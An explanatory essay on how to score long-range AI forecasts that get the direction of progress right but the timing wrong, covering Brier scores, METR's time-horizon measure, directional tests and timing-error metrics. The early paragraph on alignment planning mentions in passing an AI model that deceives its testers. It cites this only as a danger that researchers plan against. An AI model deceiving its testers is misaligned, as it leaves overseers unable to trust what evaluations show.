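# Scoring long-range AI forecasts that get the direction right but the timing wrong

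## Direction, size and timing: three ways a forecast can miss

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do at some later date, or about what will follow from it. Researchers, company heads, survey panels and hobbyists have made such forecasts since the 1950s. Many predicted something that did happen, but years earlier or later than they expected. These forecasts are hard to score fairly. Scoring only the date gives no credit to people who foresaw something that others missed. But if the date is ignored, nearly all forecasters get credit, because a prediction that machines will get better at a task eventually comes true for most tasks.

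People who plan work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) need to know which dangers are coming, because a defence against AI-written malware does little about a model that deceives its testers. They also need to know how long they have to prepare. A six-year research programme is a sensible answer to a danger that arrives in 2035 but almost useless if the same danger arrives in 2028. Existing forecasts leave the time available very uncertain. A researcher at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, noted that one parameter in the well-known AI Futures timelines model can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder" AI anywhere between 2028 and 2050. There is little data on this parameter, which governs how sharply progress speeds up.

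The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* argues that AI forecasting questions rarely bear on a decision that anyone has to make. One of its examples is a tournament question about how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030. It favors questions such as whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, though it acknowledges that these may be worse by forecasters' usual standards.

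### Four forms of forecast

Nearly every forecast takes one of four forms, and the form decides which mistakes a judge can see.

- A point date names when something will happen: "AI will do month-long software tasks in 2030."
- A value on a date names how much of something there will be. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed old long-range forecasts, cites one from 1977 that put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon.
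- A yes/no event by a deadline fixes the date in advance. The political scientist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether a given state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within the next ten or 25 years.
- A probability distribution over dates spreads the forecaster's belief out, for instance 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030 and 85% by 2045, with the last 15% left for "later or never".

Many old predictions are too vague to score, and even among the rest, the type of miss is not always clear. A 1972 forecast in the same review was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million "by the year 2000". If the true level had been 375, the forecast would have been a near miss when read as an estimate for that date, but a plain failure when read as a deadline.

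A probability distribution over dates gives more information than a single date or an answer about one deadline. Readers can use it to work out a single date or the probability for any deadline, but they can't recover the distribution from a single date.

### One invented forecast and its errors

In an invented example, the best AI model scores 30% on a benchmark, a fixed set of exam questions, at the start of 2024, and the best score has been rising by 10 points a year. A forecaster writes that progress will speed up and that the best score will be 90% at the start of 2028, which requires 15 points a year. Progress instead slows to 8 points a year, so the best score is 62% at the start of 2028, and no model reaches 90% until the middle of 2031.

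The forecaster expected progress to be faster than the old trend, but it was slower. This is an error of direction because the sign of the change was wrong. Directional accuracy is how often a forecaster gets the sign right over many forecasts. The size error is the gap between the forecast value and the actual value on the date in question, here 90 minus 62, or 28 points. The timing error is the gap between the forecast date and the actual date, here three and a half years. It can also be expressed as a ratio of waiting times. The wait was 7.5 years instead of 4, or almost 1.9 times as long.

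Whether a forecast got the direction right depends on what it is compared with. The same forecaster was right when compared with "no change", because the score did go up. Tetlock avoided this ambiguity by stating the comparison in some of his questions. For example, he asked whether a country's economic growth would accelerate, decelerate or stay about the same.

A baseline forecast follows a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Producing one takes no insight, so a forecaster has to beat it to show any skill. In the invented case, extending the old trend beats the forecaster on both size and timing. It gives 70% at the start of 2028, an error of 8 points against the forecaster's 28. It also puts the 90% mark at the start of 2030, which is a year and a half too early, while the forecaster's date is three and a half years too early.

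Without a baseline, a good record may only mean that the forecaster chose easy questions. Open Philanthropy's example is predicting that the world's population will be larger than 5 billion in ten years. It also found that most past forecasting exercises offer no baseline, which is one reason it learned so little from them.

### Probabilities, deadlines and the median date

A probability forecast is usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster put 80% on "the best score reaches 90% by 1 January 2028" and it did not happen by then. The forecaster's Brier score would be (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If it had happened in time, the Brier score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores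 0.25.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they report 100% instead, their expected score worsens to 0.20. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

Brier scores need a baseline for comparison. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites a score of 0.07 for experts who predicted slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead, and calls it "not terrible". How good that score is depends on how often such variables change. If 7.5% of the events in a set of questions happen, someone who knows nothing about any of them and answers 7.5% to every question also scores about 0.07.

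"No change" is a misleading baseline for rare events. In the essay's example, a catastrophic pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is correct, but scores worse in every year without a pandemic than a rival who always says 0%. Over a typical stretch of 50 years with one pandemic, the correct forecaster's Brier scores add up to 0.98 and the rival's to 1.00. Lower is better, so the correct forecaster finishes only slightly ahead.

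Deadlines cause a different problem, because a forecast that comes true slightly late gets the same score as one that never comes true. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will reach 90% on the invented benchmark by 1 January 2028, and a model does so on 1 February. The judge closed the question on 1 January and recorded a 0, so the forecaster scores 0.64. The score would also be 0.64 if the benchmark's answer key were faulty and no model could ever pass 88%, because the judge records only whether the threshold was reached by closing day. These two cases are very different for a planner, since in the first the capability is only a month away.

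Asking about several deadlines recovers some of the information that a single question loses. With a second deadline in January 2029, the late event is recorded as 1, while the impossible one is still recorded as 0. Adding more deadlines eventually gives a full distribution over dates, which forecasting researchers evaluate with the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

Readers tend to reduce such a distribution to its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, which is 2030 in the distribution given earlier. The forecaster gives as much probability to "after 2030, or never" as to "by 2030", so an event that arrives in 2034 is only weak evidence against them. Ten events that all arrive after their median dates are stronger evidence. If the events were independent, that would happen about once in a thousand tries.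 AI milestones are not independent, though, because one general slowdown or speed-up moves many of them together.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to forecasting a value on a given date, because models reach the top score within a few years. Many recent AI forecasts therefore use the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of a task, measured by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced this measure.

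The procedure starts with people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that range from one second to 30 hours of human work. They had skilled professionals attempt most of them and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, t (for some longer tasks they had to estimate it). They then ran each AI model on the tasks about eight times and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

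p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Extending that trend, Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

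People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model works alone for two hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also does not mean the model can do every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons were four to six times shorter at a stricter 80% success rate.

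Forecasters can rely more on the slope of the trend than on the estimate for any one model. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every seven months, that factor shifts the forecast date by only a little over eight months.

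Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight extrapolation can go wrong for that reason alone.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the METR-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as a refutation of the charts. It seems at least as plausible that the charts describe a different kind of work, since METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be graded by a computer, and METR has also found horizons that differ by orders of magnitude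 between domains. Either way, the gap affects forecast dates, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly three years at the seven-month pace, and more if the gap is widening, as Naam argues.

METR has also had to change its task suite. By May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November its researchers published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did poorly on some of those. For example, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A forecast about "the time horizon" therefore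 has to specify the tasks and the success rate.

### AGI and the moving finish line

The same difficulty is far worse for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most popular subject of AI forecasts. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Yet at the same launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this remark as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term.

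Others date the arrival of AGI differently. Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had already argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was here, because language models could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI long before the current boom, told Musser that today's systems still do not qualify. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading.

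If someone had predicted in 2015 that AGI would arrive in 2026, the forecast would be three years too late by Agüera y Arcas's definition, exactly right by Brockman's, and too early by Bach's, though nobody yet knows by how much. The size of the timing error depends on the definition of AGI, since the forecast and the machines are the same in each case.

A forecast can be ambiguous even if it names a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and describes how results on one candidate, ARC-AGI-3, can depend on the set-up. The test requires a model to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. A forecast of "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would be true or false depending on which software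 was used, a detail that few forecasters would think to specify.

Some people have tried to define their terms in advance. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Another approach, which *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* credits to the think tank CSET, is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. This takes forecasters more time and still leaves some notions, such as "disempowering humanity", about as ambiguous as before.

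## Testing whether a forecaster can call the direction

Errors in direction are the simplest to test for, and financial economists have had formal tests since at least 1981. The tests use a table with two rows for what the forecaster predicted and two columns for what happened. Suppose a price rose in 14 of 20 periods and fell in the other 6, and a forecaster named Ada correctly predicted 10 of the rises and 4 of the falls.

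| | Price rose | Price fell | All periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada said "up" | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Ada said "down" | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All periods | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Ada and Ben each called the direction correctly in 14 of 20 periods, a hit rate of 70%. But Ben said "up" every time, so his forecasts gave no information about whether any particular period would go up or down.

Comparing hit rates with a coin toss does not separate Ada from Ben. A fair coin would be right 14 or more times out of 20 about 6% of the time, so they look equally promising. More data makes the comparison worse. If the price kept rising in 70% of periods, Ben would be right 140 times out of 200, and a fair coin would do that well less than once in a million attempts.

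### The Henriksson-Merton condition

Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, tackled this problem for "market timers", investment managers who predict whether shares will return more than riskless securities. Their solution was to judge rises and falls separately. Let p₁ be the chance that the forecaster says "down" when a fall is coming, and p₂ the chance that they say "up" when a rise is coming. The forecasts have positive value if

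p₁ + p₂ > 1

Ada's sum is 4/6 + 10/14, or 1.38. Ben's is 0 + 1, or 1. A forecaster who ignores the market and says "up" at random 60% of the time can also expect a sum of 1 (0.4 + 0.6). A perfect forecaster gets 2.

The threshold is 1 because p₁ + p₂ > 1 is the same as p₂ > 1 − p₁, where 1 − p₁ is how often the forecaster says "up" before a fall. The forecaster must therefore say "up" before a larger share of rises than of falls. Ada said "up" before 71% of the rises and 33% of the falls. In her record, the chance of a rise was 83% after she said "up" and 50% after she said "down". In Ben's record it was always 70%, the same as without his forecasts, which is why Henriksson and Merton compare forecasts like his to a stopped clock.

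A sum below 1 can also be informative. A forecaster who is always wrong has a sum of 0, but is as useful as one who is always right if listeners know to do the opposite. Henriksson and Merton doubt that such forecasters exist, because anyone with that much information would probably notice that their forecasts were reversed. They therefore prefer a one-sided test, which treats a very low sum as bad luck and checks only whether a sum is too high to be luck.

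Their test is exact and needs no assumptions about how prices behave. It takes as given the totals in the table, which are six falls and eight "down" calls by Ada. It then calculates the chance that at least four of those calls would have landed on falls if she had scattered them at random over the 20 periods. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight periods out of 20, and 17,290 of them include four or more of the falls. A forecaster with no skill would therefore do at least as well as Ada 13.7% of the time, or about one time in seven.

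### The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic

Economists more often use a statistic from Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*. It compares the hit rate with the one that the same mix of "up" and "down" calls would get by chance. Write T for the number of periods, a for the share of periods with an actual rise, f for the share in which the forecaster said "up", and P for the hit rate. The hit rate expected by chance is

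P* = af + (1 − a)(1 − f)

and the statistic is

PT = (P − P*) / √(V(P) − V(P*))

where the two variances are

V(P) = P*(1 − P*) / T

V(P*) = (2a − 1)² f(1 − f) / T + (2f − 1)² a(1 − a) / T + 4af(1 − a)(1 − f) / T²

V(P) accounts for random variation in the hit rate. V(P*) accounts for error in the chance hit rate, which is estimated from the same 20 periods. If the forecaster has no skill and the sample is large, PT follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time.

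For Ada, a is 0.7 and f is 0.6, so P* is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. Her hit rate is 0.16 higher. V(P) is 0.01242 and V(P*) is 0.00284, and the square root of their difference is 0.0979. Dividing 0.16 by 0.0979 gives a PT of about 1.635, just below the one-sided 5% critical value.

For Ben, f is 1, so P* is 0.7, equal to his hit rate, and the numerator is zero. Both variances are 0.0105, so the denominator is also zero and the statistic is undefined. A judge should treat this result as no evidence of skill, which is consistent with Ben's Henriksson-Merton sum of 1.

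The two methods measure the same thing. The numerator of the PT fraction always equals 2a(1 − a) times the amount by which the Henriksson-Merton sum exceeds 1, which for Ada is 0.42 × 0.38 = 0.16. But they give different probabilities of a record at least as good as hers arising by chance, 5.1% for a PT of 1.635 and 13.7% for the exact test. Part of the gap arises because the normal curve is smooth, while only a few tables are possible with six falls. The exact test also assumes that the totals were fixed in advance, although Ada could have said "down" nine times. The economists Diebold and Lopez (1995) call this assumption "unpalatable" in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*. Either probability makes Ada's record at most weak evidence that she can call the direction.

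### When rises and falls come in runs

Both tests assume that each period is independent of the others. In many real series this isn't true, because booms and slumps last for years, and so do forecasters' moods. If a forecaster is optimistic throughout a decade that happens to be a boom, a quarterly table would record 40 hits for one lucky coincidence.

In *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006; journal version 2009) used simulations to measure how correlation between successive values affects the tests. They generated thousands of pairs of unrelated series and counted how often each test found a connection anyway. A sound test at the 5% level should do so 5% of the time. The 1992 statistic gave false alarms in 4% to 8% of cases when periods were independent. When each value was strongly correlated with the one before (a correlation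 of 0.8), the rate was 15% with 20 periods and about 25% with 1,000.

A longer record does not fix this because the formula still counts every period as new evidence. If calls and outcomes are both that persistent, 100 periods contain roughly as much information as 37 independent ones.

The remedy starts by turning the table into a regression. Code each rise and each "up" call as 1 and everything else as 0, then fit the outcome as a constant plus β times the forecast. The usual t-ratio for β is nearly the same number as PT (1.62 for Ada). One way to allow for runs is to widen the margin of error around β, using a standard correction by Newey and West. This helps only partly. With strong persistence and smaller samples, false alarms still ran at 10% to 15%. Pesaran and Timmermann had more success by adding the previous period's outcome and forecast to the equation:

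yₜ = α + βxₜ + γyₜ₋₁ + δxₜ₋₁ + error

Here y is the outcome, x the forecast and t the period. β now measures whether the forecast adds information beyond what was already known from the previous period. The false alarm rate fell to between 5% and 7%, even with strong persistence.

This version also makes real skill harder to detect. When simulated forecasts had a weak but real connection to the outcomes, it detected the connection in 24% of samples of 100 periods if the periods were independent, but in only 14% if persistence was strong. Later papers propose other corrections. Blaskowitz and Herwartz's *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation* (2014) uses a bootstrap, which estimates the role of luck by resampling the data many times. Elsinger's *Serial Correlation in Contingency Tables* adjusts the older chi-squared test for tables of this kind.

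Correcting for persistence can change the conclusion about whether real forecasters have skill. Pesaran and Timmermann applied the tests to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of American economists, for 1992 to 2005. They checked whether the range the panel thought most likely for economic growth was the one that occurred. For growth in the current year, the 1992 statistic gave strong evidence of skill however they divided up the ranges. After they allowed for persistence, only the version with four narrow ranges still gave clear evidence of skill. For growth a year ahead, they found no ability to pick the right range. These professionals were forecasting a well-measured quantity only a year out, so a claim of directional skill over five or ten years of AI progress needs a good deal of evidence.

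### Choosing a direction that AI can fail to take

Most measures of AI capability rise, and some can never fall, such as the best score that any model has achieved on a fixed benchmark. Someone who predicts that AI will improve is therefore in Ben's position, or a slightly worse one, since Ben had six falls he could have predicted. With no falls, p₁ is zero divided by zero, and neither test will work for any forecaster, however good.

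If a measure almost always rises, its few falls do little to show whether a forecaster can call the direction. Suppose it rises 19 times and falls once, and a forecaster calls all 20 correctly. Someone who guessed "down" once at random and "up" the other 19 times would have a 1 in 20 chance of getting all 20 right, so a perfect record only just reaches the 5% significance level.

The solution is to measure direction against a benchmark other than zero change. Henriksson and Merton did this for shares. In their tables, "up" means that shares beat riskless securities, which is harder than making money. For AI, the natural benchmark is the existing trend. The forecaster's call is "faster" if they predict growth above the trend rate and "slower" if they predict growth below it, and the judge codes the outcome in the same way.

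If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, so a horizon of 2 hours should become 6.6 hours. Suppose one forecaster predicts 5 hours, another predicts 12, and the actual figure is 8. Both correctly predicted that the horizon would rise, but only the second correctly predicted that it would rise faster than the trend, even though the first forecast was closer to the actual figure.

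The judge has to set the trend line on the day of the forecast. A line fitted afterwards uses data the forecaster did not have, and it runs through the middle of the outcomes whatever they are. The judge also has to decide whether to update the line later. If progress speeds up for good and the judge keeps the old line, "faster than trend" soon becomes as safe a call as "up". If the judge refits the line every year, the question becomes whether progress will speed up again, which is harder and may not be what the forecaster meant.

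Measurement error is also a problem. With a confidence interval as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, a result of 8 hours against a trend value of 6.6 is not clearly "faster". A judge could add a middle category, "about on trend", or split the outcomes into far below, slightly below, slightly above and far above trend.

The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic extends to more than two categories, but it then counts only exact matches. Eransus and Novales (2014), in *A statistical test for forecast evaluation under a discrete loss function*, illustrate the problem with forecasts of large and small rises and falls. One model always gets the sign wrong, while another always gets it right but mistakes large changes for small ones and small ones for large. Neither ever predicts the exact category, so both get the same statistic.

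Their alternative is to set a penalty for each kind of miss in advance and compare a forecaster's average penalty with the average for unrelated forecasts. In one of their penalty schemes, the penalty is 0 for an exact match, 1 for a miss with the right sign, and 2 or 3 for a wrong sign. The model that always gets the sign right then averages 1, the one that always gets it wrong averages 2.5, and forecasts unrelated to the outcomes would average 1.5. This seems better suited to AI than exact matching, because a planner who expected progress slightly above trend and got progress far above it still had the direction right.

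### A rise that informed rivals denied

Some important AI forecasts concern something no machine has yet done, so there is no trend to compare them with. The baseline can instead be the median forecast of a panel of experts at the time. A forecaster calls "up" by giving an event a higher probability or an earlier date than the median, and "down" by giving it a lower probability or a later date. On this measure, a forecaster can earn credit for predicting a capability that most specialists thought was decades away, but not for predicting one that everyone expected.

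This baseline is easier to abuse than a trend. The rivals' view has to have been recorded before the event, since people tend to remember their opponents as more stubborn than they were. The rivals also have to be well informed, because somebody will always have denied that a given thing could happen. And the table has to include every question on which the forecaster and the panel disagreed. If it includes only those where the panel was too cautious, anyone who always bets on faster progress will have a perfect record.

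Ben is again an example of that last kind of forecaster. The statistic is undefined for anyone who expects more than the panel on every question (f = 1) or less on every question (f = 0). This makes it hard to use for judging worldviews, because a person with a firm view of AI progress may be on the same side of every question for years. They may well be right, but the test cannot distinguish insight from habit, and if AI boomed, every habitual optimist would appear equally insightful.

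A judge can test whether a forecaster can call the direction if the forecaster's predictions differ by subject, for instance if they expect faster progress than the panel does in software and slower progress in robotics. The judge can then check whether progress beat the panel's expectations more often where the forecaster said it would.

### How many calls a test would need

If each call were independent of the others, a forecaster as accurate as Ada would need about 50 calls to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. That assumes 70% of outcomes go one way, as hers did. If 90% did, she would need about 100 calls. A weaker forecaster, who correctly calls 60% of the "faster" outcomes and 60% of the "slower" ones, would need about 155 calls even if the outcomes were split equally.

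The simulations in Pesaran and Timmermann had similar results. Forecasts that were right about 80% of the time passed the test in 73% of samples with 20 periods and 99% of samples with 50. Forecasts that were right about 56% of the time passed in only 27% of samples with 100 periods and 83% of samples with 500.

At one call a year, 50 calls take 50 years, and few AI benchmarks stay useful for even five. Forecasting more often helps only partly, because the forecasts then overlap. If someone predicts every quarter how far AI will advance over the next year, each forecast shares nine months with the next. Diebold and Lopez describe a cautious way to handle such overlaps when testing forecast errors. Applied here, it would split the record into four series, one for each quarter of the year, and test each at a stricter significance level of 1.25% instead of 5%. Thirteen years of quarterly calls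 would then give four series of 13 calls each.

Calls on many benchmarks at once are not independent, because a general speed-up moves most of the benchmarks together. Suppose a forecaster makes ten calls a year for ten years, and that within each year the calls have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, as do the outcomes. The 100 calls then provide as much evidence as about 31 independent ones, too few to give a forecaster of Ada's accuracy a good chance of passing. Asking about subjects that do not move together, such as chip production, robotics and how fast businesses adopt AI, would raise that number.

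The smallest record that can pass the exact test at 5% is six independent calls, all correct, on three "faster" outcomes and three "slower" ones. With a single mistake, a record of that size would fail. For shorter or messier records, the table is still worth drawing up before calculating a statistic, because it shows whether the forecaster ever made a call in the other direction.

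## Telling a timing error from an error of size

A forecast that gets the direction right can still be wrong about size, timing or both. Economists usually measure forecast error with the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared gaps between forecast and actual values. The MSE compares these values date by date, so a judge who sees only the MSE cannot tell whether the forecaster was wrong about the size of a change or its timing.

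### Theil's three parts

The econometrician Henri Theil split the MSE into three parts. Write F̄ and Ā for the average forecast and the average outcome, s(F) and s(A) for their standard deviations, and r for the correlation between them. Then

MSE = (F̄ − Ā)² + (s(F) − s(A))² + 2(1 − r) × s(F) × s(A)

The bias part is large if the forecasts are too high or too low on average. The variance part is large if they swing too much or too little. The covariance part is the remaining error, which arises when forecasts and outcomes fail to move together. According to The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients*, the usual reading is that the covariance part is "unsystematic" and that a good forecaster should have nearly all their error there.

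A short invented series shows what happens to a delay. The forecaster predicts every value of a surge correctly, but two periods late.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both rows have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.4, so the bias and variance parts are zero. The MSE is 8, all of it in the covariance part. The label "unsystematic" is wrong here, since the whole error is a constant delay. The total MSE doesn't separate timing errors from errors of size either, because a forecaster who timed the surge perfectly but put its peak at 17 instead of 8 would have an MSE of 8.1.

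There is a second version of the split, which Granger and Newbold preferred because even the best possible forecast should not be expected to vary as much as the outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fit a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts, and divide the error into a mean, a slope and a residual component:

MSE = (F̄ − Ā)² + (s(F) − r × s(A))² + (1 − r²) × s(A)²

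The slope component is the error that the forecaster could have removed by making all the swings larger or smaller. For the late surge, it is 4.7 of the total MSE of 8, or 59%. Correcting the forecast with the fitted line would make it nearly flat, between 2.1 and 3.2 in every period, and cut the MSE to 3.3. The delay is therefore counted as an exaggeration, even though moving the forecast two periods earlier would have cut the MSE to zero.

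How Theil's split classifies a timing error also depends on the shape of the curve. If the actual series rises by 10 points every period, a forecast that runs two periods late is always 20 points too low, and the entire error counts as bias. If the series doubles every period, the late forecast is always a quarter of the actual value, and the error is divided between bias and variance, with no covariance part. A two-period delay can therefore appear in any of the three parts.

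### The double penalty

Meteorologists have long known a version of this problem. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a forecaster correctly predicts a storm but puts it in the wrong place, the MSE counts the error twice, once for missing the storm where it was and once for predicting it where it wasn't. A forecast that gets the timing wrong is also penalized twice. In the ten-period example, the forecaster who foresaw the surge but mistimed it scores worse than someone who predicted no surge at all (2 in every period, for an MSE of 4.4) and someone who predicted the average of 3 throughout (an MSE of 3.4).

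Scoring can also penalize a timing error twice when the forecasts are probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of a recession next year and 10% the year after, and the recession comes in the second year. Each forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, for a total of 1.62. A rival who said 10% for both years gets 0.01 and 0.81, for a total of 0.82, about half the penalty.

Forecasters who know they will be judged by squared error have a reason to understate changes they can't time. Subich and colleagues show this for a series with a standard deviation of 1. If the forecasts have standard deviation s and correlation r with the outcomes, the expected mean squared error (MSE) is s² + 1 − 2sr, which is lowest when s equals r. At a correlation of 0.5, forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes have an expected MSE of 1, the same as a flat line. Halving the size of their swings reduces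 it to 0.75.

Weather models trained on squared error compensate for poor timing and placement by predicting smaller swings. Three and a half days ahead, the AI weather model GraphCast forecast a version of winter storm Eunice that was too weak and too smooth. Subich and colleagues changed the training objective so that the model could no longer compensate this way. Its effective resolution, roughly the finest detail it reproduces realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. An AI forecaster has a similar incentive to predict mild progress every year instead of a leap in one particular year.

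On a series that changes slowly, a timing error can instead escape notice. *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast* (2020) describes a neural network that predicted geomagnetic storms with apparently high accuracy and correlation. Its forecasts of each storm's main phase were late by the whole forecast horizon, so a forecast for six hours ahead would be six hours late. Someone who repeated the latest measurement would make the same error. A judge can catch this with another of Theil's measures, the U statistic. Diebold and Lopez define it as the forecast's MSE divided by that of a "no change" forecast, so repeating the latest value gives exactly 1.

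### Windows around turning points

The simplest remedy is to count a predicted date as a hit if it falls within a set period, called a tolerance window, around the actual date. *Electrical peak demand forecasting* (2021) gives the hit rate, the share of predictions that are hits, as the usual measure for predictions of when electricity demand will peak. In recession forecasting, the window surrounds a turning point, when the economy starts to shrink or starts to grow again.

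A wide window lets many wrong calls pass as timing errors. In the sample used in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), economies were in recession in about 12% of years. If those years were scattered at random, a recession call for a randomly chosen year would have a 32% chance of landing within one year of a recession and a 47% chance of landing within two. Someone who predicted a recession every third year would never miss one by more than a year. The judge therefore has to fix the window in advance, count false alarms, and match each call to no more than one recession.

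Diebold and Rudebusch (1989), in *Scoring the Leading Indicators*, scored probabilities instead of hits. They studied an American index made up of series that tend to turn before the wider economy does. They converted the index into a running probability of a turning point and applied scoring rules to it. The main score that Diebold and Lopez describe for such forecasts is twice the Brier score, and it has three parts:

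score = base-rate score + calibration error − resolution

The base-rate score is what someone would get by always stating the average frequency. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from the frequencies that followed, and Diebold and Rudebusch calculated it by grouping the probabilities into ten bands. Resolution measures how much those frequencies differ from band to band.

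Suppose an index is used each month to forecast whether a downturn will begin within five months, and the answer is yes in 10 months out of 100. The index gives 40% in 20 of the months and 2.5% in the other 80. If eight of the ten "yes" months are among the 20, the score is 0.135, better than the 0.18 for always saying 10%. If the warnings come so late that none of the ten is among the 20, the score is 0.255, worse than always saying 10%. A judge can choose a longer horizon, such as two years, but that helps only warnings that came early. A warning issued after the downturn has begun is still wrong however long the horizon. Statisticians also revise the index after publishing it, so a fair test has to use the figures available at the time.

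### Shifting and stretching the forecast

Other methods shift forecast values in time to find the best fit. Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts*, considered forecasts of single households' electricity use, which network operators could use to plan when to charge a battery. For that purpose, forecasting a peak at roughly the right time is much better than forecasting no peak. Their measure allows each forecast value to move by up to w periods and uses the arrangement with the smallest error.

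In an example from Haben and colleagues, a flat forecast had an error of 0.82 and a forecast with a slightly misplaced peak had an error of 0.99. With w set to 3, the misplaced peak's error fell to 0.20, the same as a very good forecast's, while the flat forecast's error stayed at 0.82. The researchers suggest also reporting the average distance that values had to move, so that the timing error isn't lost.

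If w is large enough, a forecast of a boom followed by a slump will fit a slump followed by a boom. But for a series that only rises, the method can't reduce the measured error, because the forecasts and outcomes are both already in ascending order and no rearrangement can bring them closer together. The method is therefore nearly useless for AI, where most measures of capability only go up.

Dynamic time warping works on rising series. It matches every point in one series to one or more points in the other, always moving forward in time, and repeats points where that improves the fit. In the ten-period example, it repeats the actual series' low values before the surge and the forecast's low values after the surge. The two series then fit exactly, so the remaining size error is zero.

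The stretching reflects the timing error. *Introducing the Temporal Distortion Index* (Frías-Paredes, Mallor and colleagues, 2015) proposed the index for renewable energy forecasts. It measures how far the match departs from pairing each period with itself, as a percentage of the maximum. *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images* (2021) describes a later refinement that separates early from late distortion. The two-period delay in the example gives an index of about 25%. The same surge and delay in a 100-period record would give about 0.2%, so the index is a poor substitute for a delay in months or years.

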